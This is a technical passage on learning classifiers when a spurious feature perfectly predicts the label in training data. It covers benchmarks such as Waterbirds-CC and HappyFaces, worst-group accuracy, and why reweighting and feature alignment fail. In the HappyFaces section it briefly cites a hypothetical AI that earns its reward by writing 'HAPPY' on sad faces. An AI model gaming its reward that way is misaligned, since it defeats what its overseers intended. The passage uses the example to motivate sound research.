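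Paired images avoid this because the experimenter chooses every combination. In the target version of MNIST-CIFAR, digits and vehicles occur independently. Daniels and colleagues also use a version that combines digits with pictures of clothes, and they vary the target mix rate from 0.1 to 1 because a method tuned to one rate may fail at another. Readers comparing plots could confuse this rate with the "mix ratio" in Lee and colleagues, which describes the source data, where 0 means a complete correlation and 1 means that the source matches the target.

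More controlled tests are less realistic, and small design choices can affect their results. Lee and colleagues tested a competing method on collages of four small images, each of which predicts the label, and found that doubling the resolution made the method miss three of the four features.

### HappyFaces and the exchange about it

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, released another benchmark in the 2022 post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each of its HappyFaces images shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled data, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled data contain all four combinations, and the validation set has equal numbers of each.

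Interest in this problem comes from AI safety. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong imagines an AI that is rewarded for images labelled as happy and then becomes able to change the text. It could earn the reward by writing "HAPPY" on sad faces.

HappyFaces requires a method to produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text, and treats neither feature as the correct one. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling an ambiguous image. The benchmark scores a method by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and by average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%. According to the post, mostly random behaviour can still reach 75%. For example, two copies of a perfect text classifier would score 100% on text and 50% on expression, which averages 75%.

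In the comments, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave pointed to Waterbirds, a related dataset with a strong but imperfect correlation. Gleave suggested that filtering it to make the correlation perfect would give an equally challenging but more natural task. Waterbirds-CC is Waterbirds filtered in this way.

Gleave's point about realism is fair, since archives contain more photographs of ducks on water than in forests, while few people write moods across faces. But the Waterbirds photographs are composites too. Whether the two tasks are equally hard depends on the mix rate, the share of target photographs that are conflict cases. That share is half in Waterbirds, whereas methods score better on HappyFaces if they need far fewer conflict cases, so a fair comparison would need a lower mix rate in Waterbirds too.

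Another commenter thought HappyFaces was a clustering problem and suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four groups by similarity, then using the labelled images to recognise the two familiar groups. The other two groups could be paired with these in two ways, one giving the expression classifier and the other the text classifier. The commenter called this naive and did not expect it to win. It would fail if the images grouped by age or lighting instead. Even if it worked, it would produce both classifiers without showing which one the user wanted, as the two-world proof implies.

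In a third exchange, someone asked how to stop participants from cropping the images and training one classifier on the face and another on the word. The answer was to forbid cropping, because it relies on the participant's own knowledge of the features. One commenter agreed that cropping would be cheating on a benchmark, but would want a company selling a safety product to build in as much of that knowledge as possible. Aligned AI replied that companies should employ engineers who know the domain, and that it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of automated monitoring after deployment. These positions are mostly compatible, because a benchmark that forbids cropping measures how well a method separates features without help, while a practitioner who can crop should do so.

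### Why average accuracy misleads

The background rule's target error equals the mix rate, so at r = 0.1 it has an average accuracy of 90% while getting every conflict case wrong. Here it is beside two other classifiers:

| Classifier | Average, r = 0.1 | Average, r = 0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the background | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin on every photograph | 50% | 50% | 50% |
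| Follows the bird, with 15% errors in every group | 85% | 85% | 85% |

At r = 0.1, average accuracy favours the background classifier over one that has learned to recognise birds.

Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. It is the lowest accuracy among groups of test data, with one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. Even with the incomplete correlation in the original Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

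The way average accuracy is computed also needs checking. Because the Waterbirds test set has more conflict cases than the training set, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. With these weights, a classifier that uses only the background would average 95% on the original benchmark. It would average 100% with the training shares from Waterbirds-CC, because the conflict groups would have no weight.

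A worst-group score is only informative beside two baselines, ERM and random guessing. Lee and colleagues report both for their complete-correlation tasks:

| Task | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 60.5% | 7.0% | 50% |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth and lipstick | 70.9% | 57.0% | 50% |
| CelebA-CC, attractiveness and smiling | 73.1% | 41.1% | 50% |
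| CelebA-CC, wavy hair and high cheekbones | 87.0% | 71.9% | 50% |
| CelebA-CC, heavy makeup and big lips | 63.9% | 23.0% | 50% |
| MultiNLI-CC, three labels | 53.2% | 22.8% | 33.3% |

On Waterbirds-CC, a method could raise worst-group accuracy from 7% to 45% and still do worse than random guessing. The model may have learned nothing about birds and only come to rely less on the background. On the wavy-hair task, ERM already gets 71.9% in the worst group, so it must be using the hair to a large extent. Success on that task is therefore weak evidence that a method can overcome a shortcut.

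Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on the smallest groups. An accuracy of 80% measured on 56 photographs, for example, has a standard error of about five percentage points. Taking the lowest of several noisy figures also biases the result downwards. The groups cover only recorded attributes, so a high score does not rule out that the model relies on a different shortcut.

For methods that produce several classifiers, Daniels and colleagues report accuracy on both features, much as HappyFaces does. They use test labels to match classifiers to features, so their score shows whether the set contains a good classifier. A user without target labels would still have to find it.

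### How tuning brings in the missing labels

Users usually choose training settings, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or when to stop, by trying many combinations and keeping the one that does best on a validation set. If the validation set contains labelled conflict cases, this choice gives the method information that the source data lack.

Sagawa and colleagues set aside 20% of the original training photographs (about 1,200) for validation, and half of these are conflict cases. In Waterbirds-CC, filtering removes 240 labelled conflict cases from the training data, but a researcher who tunes on the validation labels can still use about 600 others.

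The choice of tuning metric can greatly affect results even when the correlation is incomplete. Lee and colleagues reproduce published worst-group scores on the original Waterbirds. Just Train Twice, a reweighting method, scored 86.7% when its developers tuned it for worst-group accuracy and 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy. Another method scored 78.0% and 44.1% under the same two choices.

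Tuning on source labels alone would avoid the leak, but it probably does not work under complete correlation. Lee and colleagues argue that it works for their own method, because settings with high source accuracy also had high worst-group accuracy on the target. Daniels and colleagues object that a classifier can get a perfect source score from the spurious feature alone, and they found no correlation between source loss and target error when they tested the same method. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues ran their comparison on the original Waterbirds and CelebA, whose source data still contain conflict cases. Those cases can slightly lower the held-out source accuracy of a classifier that relies on the spurious feature, but under complete correlation there are none. Daniels and colleagues tune on a loss that combines labelled source data with unlabelled target data.

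A paper should state how many target labels it used in total, including those for tuning, early stopping and choosing among classifiers. Using sixteen labels to choose a classifier is a modest requirement if the paper reports it, but a validation set with 600 labelled conflict cases makes the problem a different one.

The two-world proof also provides a test for hidden leaks of target labels. The tester runs the whole procedure twice, once with the bird as the true label and once with the background. If the procedure uses no target labels, its two error rates must sum to at least r. If r is 0.5 and the error rate is 0.1 in both runs, the sum is 0.2, so the procedure must have used target labels somewhere.

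## Why reweighting the source examples does not help

Importance weighting is the classical remedy for covariate shift, and it works if the source covers the target. It fails when the spurious feature perfectly predicts the label in the source, because it can only multiply the losses of labelled examples, and the source has no labelled examples where the spurious feature and the label disagree.

### From source losses to target risk

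The aim is to minimise the target risk, which is the average loss over target inputs. Let L(x) be a classifier's expected loss on input x, which is the same in both domains under covariate shift. Therefore

target risk = Σ p_T(x) L(x) = Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × L(x).

The last expression is an average over source inputs, with each loss multiplied by the weight w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x). A learner can estimate it from labelled source examples alone. If foggy photographs make up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, each foggy source photograph counts three times.

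The second step divides by p_S(x), so the method needs coverage. Johansson and colleagues require p_S(x) to be at least a fixed ε > 0 for every target input. The weighted average then converges to the target risk as the sample grows, although its variance is high if ε is small. If no such ε exists, they consider the method inapplicable without modification.

The four-cell bird example has these weights:

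| Cell | Share of source | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Landbird on land | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 1/4 | undefined |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 1/4 | undefined |

A program that computes a weight for each source photograph raises no error, because it never reaches the rows where the weight is undefined. It minimises half the average source loss, which has the same minimisers as the ERM objective. The target risk also includes half the average loss on conflict cases, which the weighted objective omits. The background rule therefore has a weighted source error of 0 but a target error of 1/2.

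An average weight well below 1 suggests that the source does not cover the whole target, provided the estimated weights are accurate. If the source covers the target, the weights average 1 over the source. Otherwise they average the share of the target that the source covers, which is 1 − r in the bird problem. Rescaling the weights to average 1, which is common practice, removes this evidence and turns the objective back into exactly the ERM objective.

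### Why no other weights do better

Choosing weights other than p_T(x) / p_S(x) does not help either. The bird rule and the background rule give the same prediction on every source photograph, so they have the same loss on each one, and any weighted sum of those losses is the same for both rules. This holds even if some of the source labels are wrong.

If the labels are clean, the rule that uses the spurious feature and the rule that uses the true feature both have zero loss on every source example. With positive weights wᵢ and non-negative losses ℓᵢ, the sum Σ wᵢℓᵢ is 0 exactly when every ℓᵢ is 0, so a classifier that fits every source example minimises the loss under every positive weighting. Setting some weights to 0 does not help either, because it deletes those examples and can only add minimisers.

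The logistic loss, which most classifiers use, approaches 0 as confidence in the correct label grows but never reaches it. The rule that uses the spurious feature and the rule that doesn't can both bring the loss as close to 0 as one likes under any weighting, so neither has a lasting advantage even after reweighting.

### Group DRO

Some methods change the weights during training. The best known is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. It usually works with the groups that define worst-group accuracy, and minimises the average training loss of the worst one:

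minimise over classifiers: the largest, over groups g, of the average loss in g.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it multiplies a group's weight by an exponential function of that group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss. Groups with high loss therefore get more and more influence.

Reweighting works well when the source data contains every group. On the original Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size, tuning every method on validation images with group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for the fixed weights and 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, the fixed weights had slightly lower worst-group accuracy than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

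Group DRO's guarantee covers any target distribution that is a mixture of the training groups. When the background perfectly predicts the label, the only training groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. No mixture of these contains a waterbird on land, so the guarantee does not cover the actual target. The two groups are also the two classes, so group DRO can only shift weight between waterbirds and landbirds.

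### Methods that look for conflict cases

Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dispensed with this by using a first model's mistakes as a substitute. Just Train Twice (JTT) works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
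3. Train a second network on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated many times.

The first network has to stop early. If it trains for too long, it can fit every example and leave the error set empty.

On the original Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM does worst, but that group made up only 19.1% of the set. The reported figures imply that the set contained roughly 257 photographs and that just over half of them showed waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that these photographs were in the set because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these photographs from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

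Under complete correlation, if the first network fits the source perfectly, the error set is empty and the second stage is ordinary ERM. If training of the first network stops earlier, the error set contains only photographs in which bird and background match, most of them probably waterbirds. Repeating these photographs balances the classes better and gives more weight to unusual examples, but the second network still cannot learn from them whether the bird or the background determines the label.

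Newer methods use signals other than the first model's mistakes to choose which examples to upweight. Kumar's method flags photographs whose predictions change under blurring. On the original Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the photographs in each conflict group, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because those last two groups are much larger, 293 of the 462 flagged photographs were still false alarms. If the false-alarm rates stayed the same on Waterbirds-CC, the method would flag about 293 photographs, all of them false alarms. It would then give them as much total weight as all the other photographs, with no sign to the user that anything was wrong.

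*Let Samples Speak* uses a more cautious method, which excludes any class in which no example lies closer to another class's average than to its own. In the simplified data model behind the method, when a strong spurious feature correlates completely with the label, no class contains such an example except through noise, so the method would exclude every class.

Another option is to leave the source losses alone and reweight the trained model's outputs. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, train a model to predict the label y and the spurious feature z together, and then adjust its probabilities to the target:

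p_T(y, z | x) ∝ p_S(y, z | x) × p_T(y, z) / p_S(y, z).

The adjustment relies on the assumption that images with a given label and spurious feature look the same in both domains, and it uses an estimate of p_T(y, z) from unlabelled target data. It improved on ERM in shifted targets, including in tests on chest X-rays. But in the bird example, p_S(y, z) is 0 for waterbirds on land. A well-fitted source model also gives that combination a probability of 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. The zero also affects the estimate of p_T(y, z), which starts from the source shares and updates them by multiplication, so a share that starts at 0 stays there.

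### How the method degrades as conflict cases disappear

A source with very few conflict cases is nearly as bad as one with none. Of the 4,795 photographs in Waterbirds, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, while the conflict cases are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. If each group makes up a quarter of the target, reweighting gives each photograph in a group of size n_g the weight 4,795 / (4n_g), which is 0.34 for a landbird on land and 21.4 for a waterbird on land.

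Unequal weights make an average less reliable, because a few examples dominate it. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 16 / (1/3,498 + 1/1,057 + 1/184 + 1/56) ≈ 652.

So the 4,795 photographs are worth about 650. The next table keeps the two large groups fixed and shrinks the conflict groups:

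| Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 56 | 21 | 652 |
| 10 | 10 | 114 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,139 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

When the conflict groups are small, the effective sample size is about eight times the number of photographs in each conflict group. The size of the two large groups barely affects it, so collecting more ordinary photographs won't help.

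If the last two conflict cases disappear and the user balances the two groups that remain, the effective sample size rises from 8 to about 3,250. A practitioner who uses this number to check the weights would see it improve just when weighting can no longer solve the problem.

The weighted error changes just as abruptly. With one photograph in each conflict group, the background rule misclassifies two photographs that together carry half the total weight, so its weighted error is 1/2. Without those two photographs, its weighted error is 0. In principle, two conflict cases are enough to give the bird rule a lower weighted error than the background rule. But a large network can also follow the background and memorise the two exceptions, which gives zero training error under any weighting of the training data.

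### Reweighting can fail even with conflict cases

Byrd and Lipton observed in 2019 that the effect of importance weights on deep networks fades as training continues. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind about algorithms that give each training example a weight, possibly a different one at every step, and follow the gradient of the weighted loss. These algorithms include importance weighting, group DRO and ERM itself.

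The main idea is visible in a linear model, which predicts θ·x for an input x and a parameter vector θ. With squared loss and step size η, each update is

θ_new = θ_old − η Σ qᵢ (θ_old·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where qᵢ is the current weight of example i. The proof then has three steps:

1. Every update adds some multiple of each training input xᵢ to θ. The weights affect the multiples, but the total change in θ is always a combination of the same inputs.
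2. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, exactly one such combination fits all the labels.
3. If the training error goes to 0, θ must converge to that one solution, whatever the weights were.

For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label −1, and training starts from θ = 0. Training can only reach vectors of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1, b = −1 and θ = (1, −1, 0). If the second example gets a hundred times the weight, training takes a different path but still ends at this θ. Other vectors, such as (0, −2, 1), also fit both labels, but training from θ = 0 cannot reach them under any weighting.

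Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The theorem extends to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, which behave almost like linear models. With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but in a linear model their direction converges to the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible and does not depend on the example weights. Adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters changes little. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions of a wide network trained with squared loss differ from those of plain ERM by at most order √ε.

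These theorems assume that the model is linear or extremely wide, the example weights converge to positive values, the step size is small, and training continues until the error is close to 0. Ordinary networks meet these conditions only approximately. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to 100% accuracy on the training data, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on the CelebA faces, but on Waterbirds group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

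The theorem applies even if the source contains conflict cases, but it depends on how the model trains. The complete-correlation argument applies to any model and any length of training, but only if the source contains no conflict cases. Practitioners can often avoid the theorem's conditions, and several papers describe how.

### Ways to make the weights count

One way is to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues did this with a much stronger penalty on the parameters, or by training for a single pass through the data. Worst-group test accuracy was:

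| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Both restrictions made ERM worse. A network that cannot fit every example must get some wrong, and under ERM the errors fall on the small groups. Group DRO prevents this, so the weights matter a great deal here. Zhai and colleagues reply that in larger tests on real applications, other researchers found no significant improvement over ERM, even with early stopping.

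Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why the benefit of reweighting depends on when training stops. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With reweighting, it improved on all of them together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, reweighting makes the network learn all these distinctions at similar speeds, but training reaches the same solution with or without it. They studied rare classes, but with spurious features too, reweighting affects the course of training more than the final solution.

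Another way is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes one that falls more slowly as confidence grows, like 1/mᵅ, where m is the margin by which the model gets an example right. The logistic loss falls roughly like e⁻ᵐ, so multiplying an example's weight by 100 is equivalent to reducing its margin by ln 100, or about 4.6, which becomes negligible as margins grow towards infinity. With the slower loss and α = 1, the same weight lets an example keep a margin ten times as large, and this ratio does not shrink as margins grow.

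The third way is to train fewer parameters than there are examples, as often happens when retraining only the last layer of a network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this case but need to be larger than usual. Let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of parameters per example. For squared loss and bell-shaped data, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

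(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ / (2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, this is 4 + 3 = 7, whereas the usual rule of weighting by the ratio of class sizes gives 4. The formula holds only if π is above δ/2. As π falls towards that value, the required weight grows without limit, and below it no weight equalises the errors. Stromberg and colleagues analyse class weights but note that weights on other subsets fit the same framework.

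All three approaches give the weights more influence over the result, which helps on the original Waterbirds because it has 240 conflict cases. It does not help on Waterbirds-CC, which has no conflict cases to weight.

### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on their complete-correlation tasks, mainly as a point of comparison, because they expected methods that upweight rare examples to fail without any. Worst-group accuracies, with the reported spread, were:

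| Task | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0 ± 1.5% | 26.5 ± 1.4% | 47.1 ± 8.9% | 50% |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth and lipstick | 57.0 ± 5.8% | 51.2 ± 5.4% | 59.3 ± 2.6% | 50% |
| CelebA-CC, attractiveness and smiling | 41.1 ± 2.6% | 59.8 ± 1.1% | 61.3 ± 2.3% | 50% |
| MultiNLI-CC, three labels | 22.8 ± 2.5% | 40.5 ± 2.3% | 39.8 ± 1.4% | 33.3% |

On Waterbirds-CC, neither method beats random guessing, but both score far above ERM. If reweighting cannot distinguish the bird rule from the background rule, why do the three results differ so much?

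The average accuracies, 60.5% for ERM, 44.6% for JTT and 55.6% for group DRO, help to explain this. Half of the Waterbirds test photographs are conflict cases, so the plain average is midway between the accuracy on conflict cases and the accuracy on matching photographs, where bird and background agree. JTT classified at least 26.5% of the conflict cases correctly, so its accuracy on matching photographs was at most 2 × 44.6 − 26.5 = 62.7%. The same calculation gives at most 64.1% for group DRO. Both methods therefore misclassified more than a third of the easy, matching photographs, which suggests that although they had come to rely less on the background, they had hardly learned to recognise birds.

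This is consistent with the two-world proof that a classifier's errors in the bird world and the background world must sum to at least r, which is 0.5 here. With mistakes on matching photographs included, the sums are at least 0.87 for JTT and 0.86 for group DRO, compared with 0.5 for a classifier that simply follows the background. The reweighted classifiers raised worst-group accuracy in the bird world, but their total error over both worlds is well above the minimum.

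The results also do not contradict the argument about reweighting, which concerns only the minimum of the training objective. Many classifiers share that minimum, and the one a network learns depends on where training starts, the path it takes and when it stops. Reweighting the examples can change which classifier the network learns without giving any information about which feature matters. At least three things could have made JTT and group DRO produce different results from ERM.

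The first is class balance. Waterbirds-CC has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, which can bias ERM toward predicting "landbird" when an image is ambiguous. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the class imbalance then favor the wrong label. Group DRO raises the weight of waterbirds if their loss is higher, and JTT probably does much the same through its error set. This can correct the predictions for some waterbirds on land even if the network has learned nothing more about birds.

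Early stopping and strong penalties may also explain the improvement. A network that has not fully fitted the source makes less confident and less consistent predictions. If its accuracy starts at 7%, any move towards random guessing will raise it.

Tuning may matter most, because the original JTT relies on labelled conflict cases in the validation set. Liu and colleagues found that a small set is enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on the original Waterbirds with 119 photographs, and 76.0% with half as many. If Lee and colleagues tuned the methods the same way, they used target labels to choose the settings, so the two-world proof no longer limits the result.

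The gains on two of the other tasks are stronger evidence for reweighting because they end above chance. For attractiveness and smiling, both methods raised worst-group accuracy from 41% to about 60%. On MultiNLI-CC, average accuracy also rose, from 53.2% to around 80%. But negation words cannot separate all three labels in that task, so even a network that relies on them has to learn other features of the sentences. Reweighting may have helped only with the part of the task that the source labels do determine.

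Lee and colleagues report that in a cleaner test, using the paired digits and vehicles, none of ERM, JTT and group DRO exceeded 50% accuracy on the target when the correlation was complete. One could measure how much of the Waterbirds-CC difference comes from the methods themselves by running ERM with balanced classes, stopping it at the same point and tuning it on the same validation labels.

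## Why aligning source and target features does not help

Reweighting fails because it uses only labelled source examples, none of which is a conflict case. Feature alignment also trains on unlabelled target photographs, which do include conflict cases such as ducks in forests. But when the background perfectly predicts the label in the source data, the alignment objective can be just as low for a network that ignores the bird as for one that ignores the background.

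### The bound behind alignment

The usual justification for alignment is an upper bound on target error by Ben-David and colleagues. For every classifier h in a class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + divergence + λ.

The source error is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. The divergence, defined earlier, measures the distance between the input distributions by comparing how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree in each domain. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of this bound for finite samples, with an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow.

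The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most the divergence.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

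Adding these up gives the source error of h, the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

A developer can estimate the first two terms: the source error from source labels, and the divergence from unlabelled inputs from both domains. But λ includes an error on the target, so estimating it requires target labels.

### How the methods use the bound

An alignment method splits the network into an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation, and a classifier that sees only the representation. It then minimises

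source loss + α × distance between source and target representations,

where α sets the strength of the alignment. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance:

- Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use the second network mentioned earlier, called the discriminator. The encoder receives the discriminator's gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns to make source and target representations hard to tell apart.
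- Methods based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare the averages of many functions of the representation in the two domains. With a suitable choice of functions, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical.
- CORAL compares only covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives the deep-learning version of its loss as the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, divided by 4d², where d is the number of features.

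All three therefore try to reduce the first two terms of the bound and leave out λ. This matters because λ depends on the encoder, so it can change during training. When classifiers see only the representation, λ is the lowest joint error that any of them can achieve. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting classifiers in this way cannot increase the divergence or reduce λ. The divergence is the largest gap over pairs of classifiers, and λ is a minimum over single classifiers, so removing classifiers cannot raise the first or lower the second. Alignment may therefore lower the divergence, which the developer can measure, while raising λ, which the developer cannot measure.

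The covariate shift assumption can also fail for the representation even if it holds for the inputs. Suppose the encoder keeps only the background. In the source, every photograph with the representation "water" shows a waterbird, but in the four-cell target only half of them do. Each photograph still has the same label, but the encoder gives photographs with different labels the same representation.

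### Two representations with the same objective

Suppose the encoder in the four-cell example can keep the bird c, the background s, or both. Source error and divergence then depend only on what it keeps, while λ also depends on whether the true label is the bird (world 1) or the background (world 2):

| Encoder keeps | Source error | Divergence | λ in world 1 | λ in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
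| Bird only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Background only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Half the source photographs show waterbirds and half have water in the background, and the same is true of the target. Each feature alone has the same distribution in both domains, so a discriminator that sees only one of them can do no better than guess the domain. In world 1, the first encoder leads to a perfect classifier and the second to one with a target error of 1/2. The bound holds for both encoders, and only λ differs. The quadrant example of Johansson and colleagues has the same kind of tie.

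Alignment does penalise the third encoder, which keeps both features. A discriminator given both features can recognise a duck in a forest as a target photograph, because the source contains none. CORAL can also detect the difference, since the covariance between bird and background is 1/4 in the source and 0 in the target. The penalty therefore pushes the encoder to discard one feature, although the data do not show which one it should discard. This is worse than keeping both features, because if the encoder discards the bird, a developer who later learns that the label is the bird can no longer fix the model by retraining only the classifier.

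The network's own bias determines which feature it ends up using. Once it has fitted the source labels with the background, both parts of the objective can already be at their minimum, in which case switching to the bird would lower neither.

In *Maximal Domain Independent Representations Improve Transfer Learning*, Li, Bertino and colleagues (2023) show how much the result can depend on where training starts. They used an alignment method that divides the representation into a part shared by both domains and a private part. The source was pictures of clothing, and the target was the same kind of picture upside down. Ordinary training reached 66.8% accuracy on the target. They then trained with an added penalty that removed information from the shared part, dropped the penalty, and continued until training converged. Target accuracy recovered to only 32.6%. When it was lowest, at 18.3% with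 the penalty on, the network still had minimal classification loss on the source, and its losses for reconstructing the pictures and separating the two parts had not risen. Li and colleagues infer that the shared part contained the labels for source pictures and random information for target pictures.

### The effect of changing the target's proportions

The tie in the bird example depends on both features having the same frequencies in the target as in the source. Now suppose the target frequencies change, but bird and background remain independent in the target. The mix rate is 1/2 in every row, so the background rule's target error in world 1 is always 1/2.

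| Target | Waterbirds | Water backgrounds | Divergence, bird only | Divergence, background only | Lower objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| More water | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.4 | Bird |
| More waterbirds | 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 0 | Background |

In the second row, alignment works as intended. The share of water backgrounds rises from 50% to 90%, so the discriminator can use the background to tell the domains apart, and training pushes the encoder to drop it.

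In the third row, the same procedure discards the bird feature. A classifier that uses the bird is still perfect in both domains, but its representation has a divergence of 0.4 because waterbirds are more common in the target domain. The background representation has zero divergence. Both representations fit the source labels perfectly, so the background scores better under the objective for any positive α.

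Alignment therefore favours the feature whose frequency stayed the same, whether or not that feature determines the label. In effect, it assumes that the class shares are the same in both domains. Known class shares can rule out the background, but the developer should be able to defend this assumption. For example, a hospital adapting a classifier to a clinic where the disease is more common has good reason to reject it.

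Waterbirds-CC, the benchmark with the conflict cases removed from the training data, happens to favour alignment. In its source data, 1,057 of the 4,555 photographs (23.2%) show waterbirds, and only those have water backgrounds. Subtracting the original training photographs from the group counts that Ying and colleagues list for the whole collection leaves 6,993 photographs, of which 22.2% show waterbirds and 50.0% have water backgrounds. Waterbirds are about as frequent in these photographs as in the source, but water backgrounds are more than twice as frequent. If an alignment method did well on this benchmark, part of the reason could be how its creators balanced the backgrounds.

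Different distances can favour different features on the same data. Suppose 10% of source photographs show waterbirds on water and the rest show landbirds on land, while the target has 50% waterbirds and 90% water backgrounds. From source to target, the frequency of waterbirds changes by 0.4 and the frequency of water backgrounds by 0.8, so a method that compares frequencies favours the bird. CORAL compares variances, and a yes-or-no feature with frequency p has variance p(1 − p). In the source, this is 0.09 for both features. In the target, it is 0.25 for the bird but still 0.09 for the background, so CORAL favours the background. This example is simplified, since real representations have many features on different scales. But the distance is usually chosen for convenience, and here that choice would decide which feature the classifier learns.

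A small distance between the source and target distributions does not mean that the source covers the target. Johansson and colleagues construct two problems, one in which the source covers the whole target and one in which a large part of the target lies outside the source. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of this distance, is smaller in the second problem, although only the first provides enough information to learn the target labels.

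### How alignment can break a solvable problem

Alignment can fail even without a spurious feature. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are labeled 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are labeled 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0 before alignment.

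An encoder can align the domains by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input, which spreads both evenly between 0 and 1. But the labels now conflict. It could also align them by mirroring the target, replacing each target input x with 2 − x, which makes the labels agree. Four points show the difference:

| Input | Domain | Label | After shifting | After mirroring the target |
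|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Source | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | Source | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | Target | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.75 | Target | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With the shifting encoder, every value between 0 and 1 has one label in the source and the opposite label in the target. Any classifier is wrong in exactly one domain at each value, so its two errors sum to 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1. A classifier that fits the source perfectly therefore gets the whole target wrong. The mirroring encoder, which is not part of the original example, keeps λ at 0. Both encoders give perfect alignment and zero source error, so the objective has the same value for both, even though one leads to zero target error and the other to complete failure on the target.

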